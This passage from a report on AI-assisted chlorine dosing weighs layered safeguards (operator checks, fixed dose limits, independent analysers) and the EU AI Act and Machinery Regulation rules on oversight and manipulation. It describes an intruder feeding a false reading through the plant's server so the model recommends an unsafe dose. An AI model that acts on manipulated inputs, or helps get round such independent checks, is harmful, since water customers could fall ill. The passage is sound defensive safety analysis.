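| Model recommends 1.6 | Operator compares the advice with the display | Fails |
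| Operator is about to enter 1.6 | Hand test of the water | Fails if the operator sees no need for it |
| Controller receives 1.6 | Minimum dose in the control program | Still works unless the intruder can change the program |
| Pump delivers 1.6 | Minimum dose fixed in separate equipment | Still works |
| Water with too little chlorine leaves the plant | Separately wired analyser that closes the outlet valve | Still works |

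The plant could make the hand test compulsory by programming the display to block a lower dose until the operator types in a test result. That would help operators who forget the test, but one who trusts the screen and is short of time could type in 0.9 without testing the water.

Several barriers are much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the zone boundary, the comparison with a second analyser and the operator's check each miss one attack in ten. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the second analyser also reports to the falsified server, an intruder who has crossed the zone boundary can defeat both the comparison and the operator's check, so one attack in ten succeeds, the same as with a single barrier.

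### A dose limit that ignores the AI and the operator

An independent safety function avoids this shared weakness because it takes no information from the AI, the operator or the server. If the flow of water at the waterworks is constant, engineers could install a small pump with no network connection that always adds 1.8 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The operator's pump would add the rest, and a mechanical stop would limit it to 1.0 milligram per litre. The total dose would stay between 1.8 and 2.8 milligrams per litre, whatever number anyone entered.

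On the third night, the model recommends 1.6 and the operator enters it, but the equipment's lower limit raises the dose to 1.8. With a demand of 1.5, this leaves a residual of 0.3, which is below the target but three times the 0.1 that the attack would otherwise have left. The limit works without detecting the intruder or identifying the false reading, because the AI and the operator can do harm only through the dose they choose, and the equipment restricts that choice.

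A dose limit cannot respond to changes in the water. The table compares the limit with the separate analyser and valve on all three nights. The valve closes if the residual falls below 0.2.

| Night | Dose entered | Chlorine demand | Residual without protection | With the dose limit | With the analyser and valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0 | 0, because 1.9 is an allowed dose | Valve closes |
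| Fouled probe | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1, because 2.0 is an allowed dose | Valve closes, unless the second probe is fouled too |
| Intruder | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Valve closes |

Raising the minimum to 2.7 would protect the town in the storm, but it would leave a residual of 1.2 on an ordinary night, more than twice the target. The analyser and valve protect against more problems because they respond to the water itself. Their errors are also more serious, because closing the outlet leaves the town dependent on its tower. If the valve stayed shut too long, falling pressure could let groundwater into the pipes. The plant could use both, with the dose limit preventing some emergencies and the valve reserved for the rest.

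#### How much protection a limit adds

IEC 61511, the standard for safety functions in the process industries, rates them by how often they fail when needed. A function at level 1 fails between one time in 10 and one in 100, and one at level 2 between one in 100 and one in 1,000. For doses that the limit can correct,

harmful doses per year = dangerously low recommendations per year × w × chance that the limit fails,

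where w is the share of wrong advice that the operator follows.

The model at the waterworks makes eight recommendations a day, or 2,920 a year. If one in 1,000 is dangerously low, that is about three a year. An operator who follows 60% of these will enter a harmful dose nearly twice a year. A limit that fails one time in 100 reduces this to about once in 57 years. The limit makes far more difference than the operator's vigilance, because with it in place, even an operator who follows every recommendation would let a harmful dose through only about once in 34 years.

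The calculation assumes that the event that makes the advice wrong does not also disable the limit. If an intruder can switch off the limit over the network, it will fail just when the plant needs it, so the invented pump has no network connection. Staff can also disable a protection, as Uber's engineers did with Volvo's braking system. Someone would soon be tempted to remove a limit that often overrode good doses.

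### The EU AI Act

CISA and its partners state that all actions under the joint guidance are voluntary. US rules are also limited for the government's own buildings. An industry coalition argued in October 2026 that no directive sets minimum security practices for operational technology in federal civilian agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*. Only seven of 22 agencies had fully met an earlier requirement to list their connected devices. In calling for such a directive, the coalition cited attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, as Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. However, the directive would not apply to town water systems.

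The EU's AI Act is binding, and it places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 of the Act concerns human oversight. The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and supply it in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate, to:

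- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names and describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

The article therefore covers misreading as well as over-reliance. Article 15 covers outside manipulation, along with accuracy and robustness. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change the systems' use, output or performance. Security measures must address data poisoning and manipulated inputs where appropriate.

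It is less clear how Article 15 would apply to the third night. The intruder changed the output by sending the model a false number through the waterworks' server, but the model processed that number correctly. The vendor could reasonably argue that the waterworks was responsible for securing its server. The waterworks could reply that a dosing model should not accept an important reading without a check on its source.

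#### Later deadlines

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that the delay was meant to allow technical standards to be ready before enforcement begins.

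The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Features that only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. A dosing model assists the operator and optimises the use of chlorine, but people can fall ill if it fails, so it should still count as a safety component. A vendor who argued that failure is harmless because a person approves every dose would be assuming that the person will catch the error, which is what the oversight rules are meant to ensure.

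Organisations that use AI also no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about it, but must instead take measures to support that knowledge, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). People who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence.

### Is awareness of the bias enough?

One criticism of Article 14 is that people can know about automation bias and still show it. The trials support this, since even physicians with AI training did worse when given wrong advice, and general warnings had mixed results. If a provider could meet the duty with a paragraph in the manual, Article 14 would do little to protect patients or water customers.

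The Act does not rely on awareness alone, because it also requires providers to build oversight measures into the system before they sell it, where this is technically feasible, and to give users the power to override or stop the system. The traffic-light trial gives some experimental support for on-screen measures.

The power to override is a weaker safeguard, because people use it only when they suspect a problem. On the night of the storm, an operator who noticed the turbidity reading could have rejected the dose of 1.9. On the third night, the operator could have rejected 1.6 at any time but had no reason to, so a stop button would not have helped either.

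Errors that nobody notices call for a safeguard that works without the operator. Article 15 lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways a provider may make a system robust, but it does not require an independent limit on the dose. Neither article requires the provider to measure how often people follow the system's wrong advice, or sets a maximum rate. A technical standard could require providers to plant errors in a trial with typical users and publish the results. Buyers could then compare dosing models by how many mistakes each one makes and how many of those mistakes operators catch.

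### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies to manufacturers of machines, which can include motor-driven dosing equipment. Its clause on "protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it, directly or remotely, does not create a hazard. They must also protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate changes, and the machine must record evidence when someone intervenes in its software.

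This clause addresses the intrusions of 2026, in which attackers rewrote control programs. It offers less protection on the third night, when an authorised operator sends a valid command to a pump that nobody has tampered with.

The regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after the AI amendments. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that industry representatives have asked for the clause to apply only from 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect. The representatives argue that the technical standard for meeting the clause is late, which leaves manufacturers little time.

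The Digital Omnibus removed AI built into machinery from the part of the AI Act where the high-risk duties apply directly. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the European Commission must instead copy those duties, including the requirements on human oversight and cybersecurity, into the Machinery Regulation. The National Law Review, however, still lists machinery among the products that must meet the high-risk duties from August 2028.

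Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change. It argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act until the Commission acts, and the Commission has until August 2028 to do so. The article gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and does not brake. The driver has to stop the truck, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model failed.

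In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Manufacturers may also use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply, according to the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP. Social Europe counters that a standard can't create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

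Both laws will reach existing plants slowly. A machine on the market before January 2027 does not have to meet the new clause. A waterworks that buys a dosing system in 2026 could still be running it in 2040, so for that plant the voluntary guidance and its own engineers' choices will matter more than the new rules.
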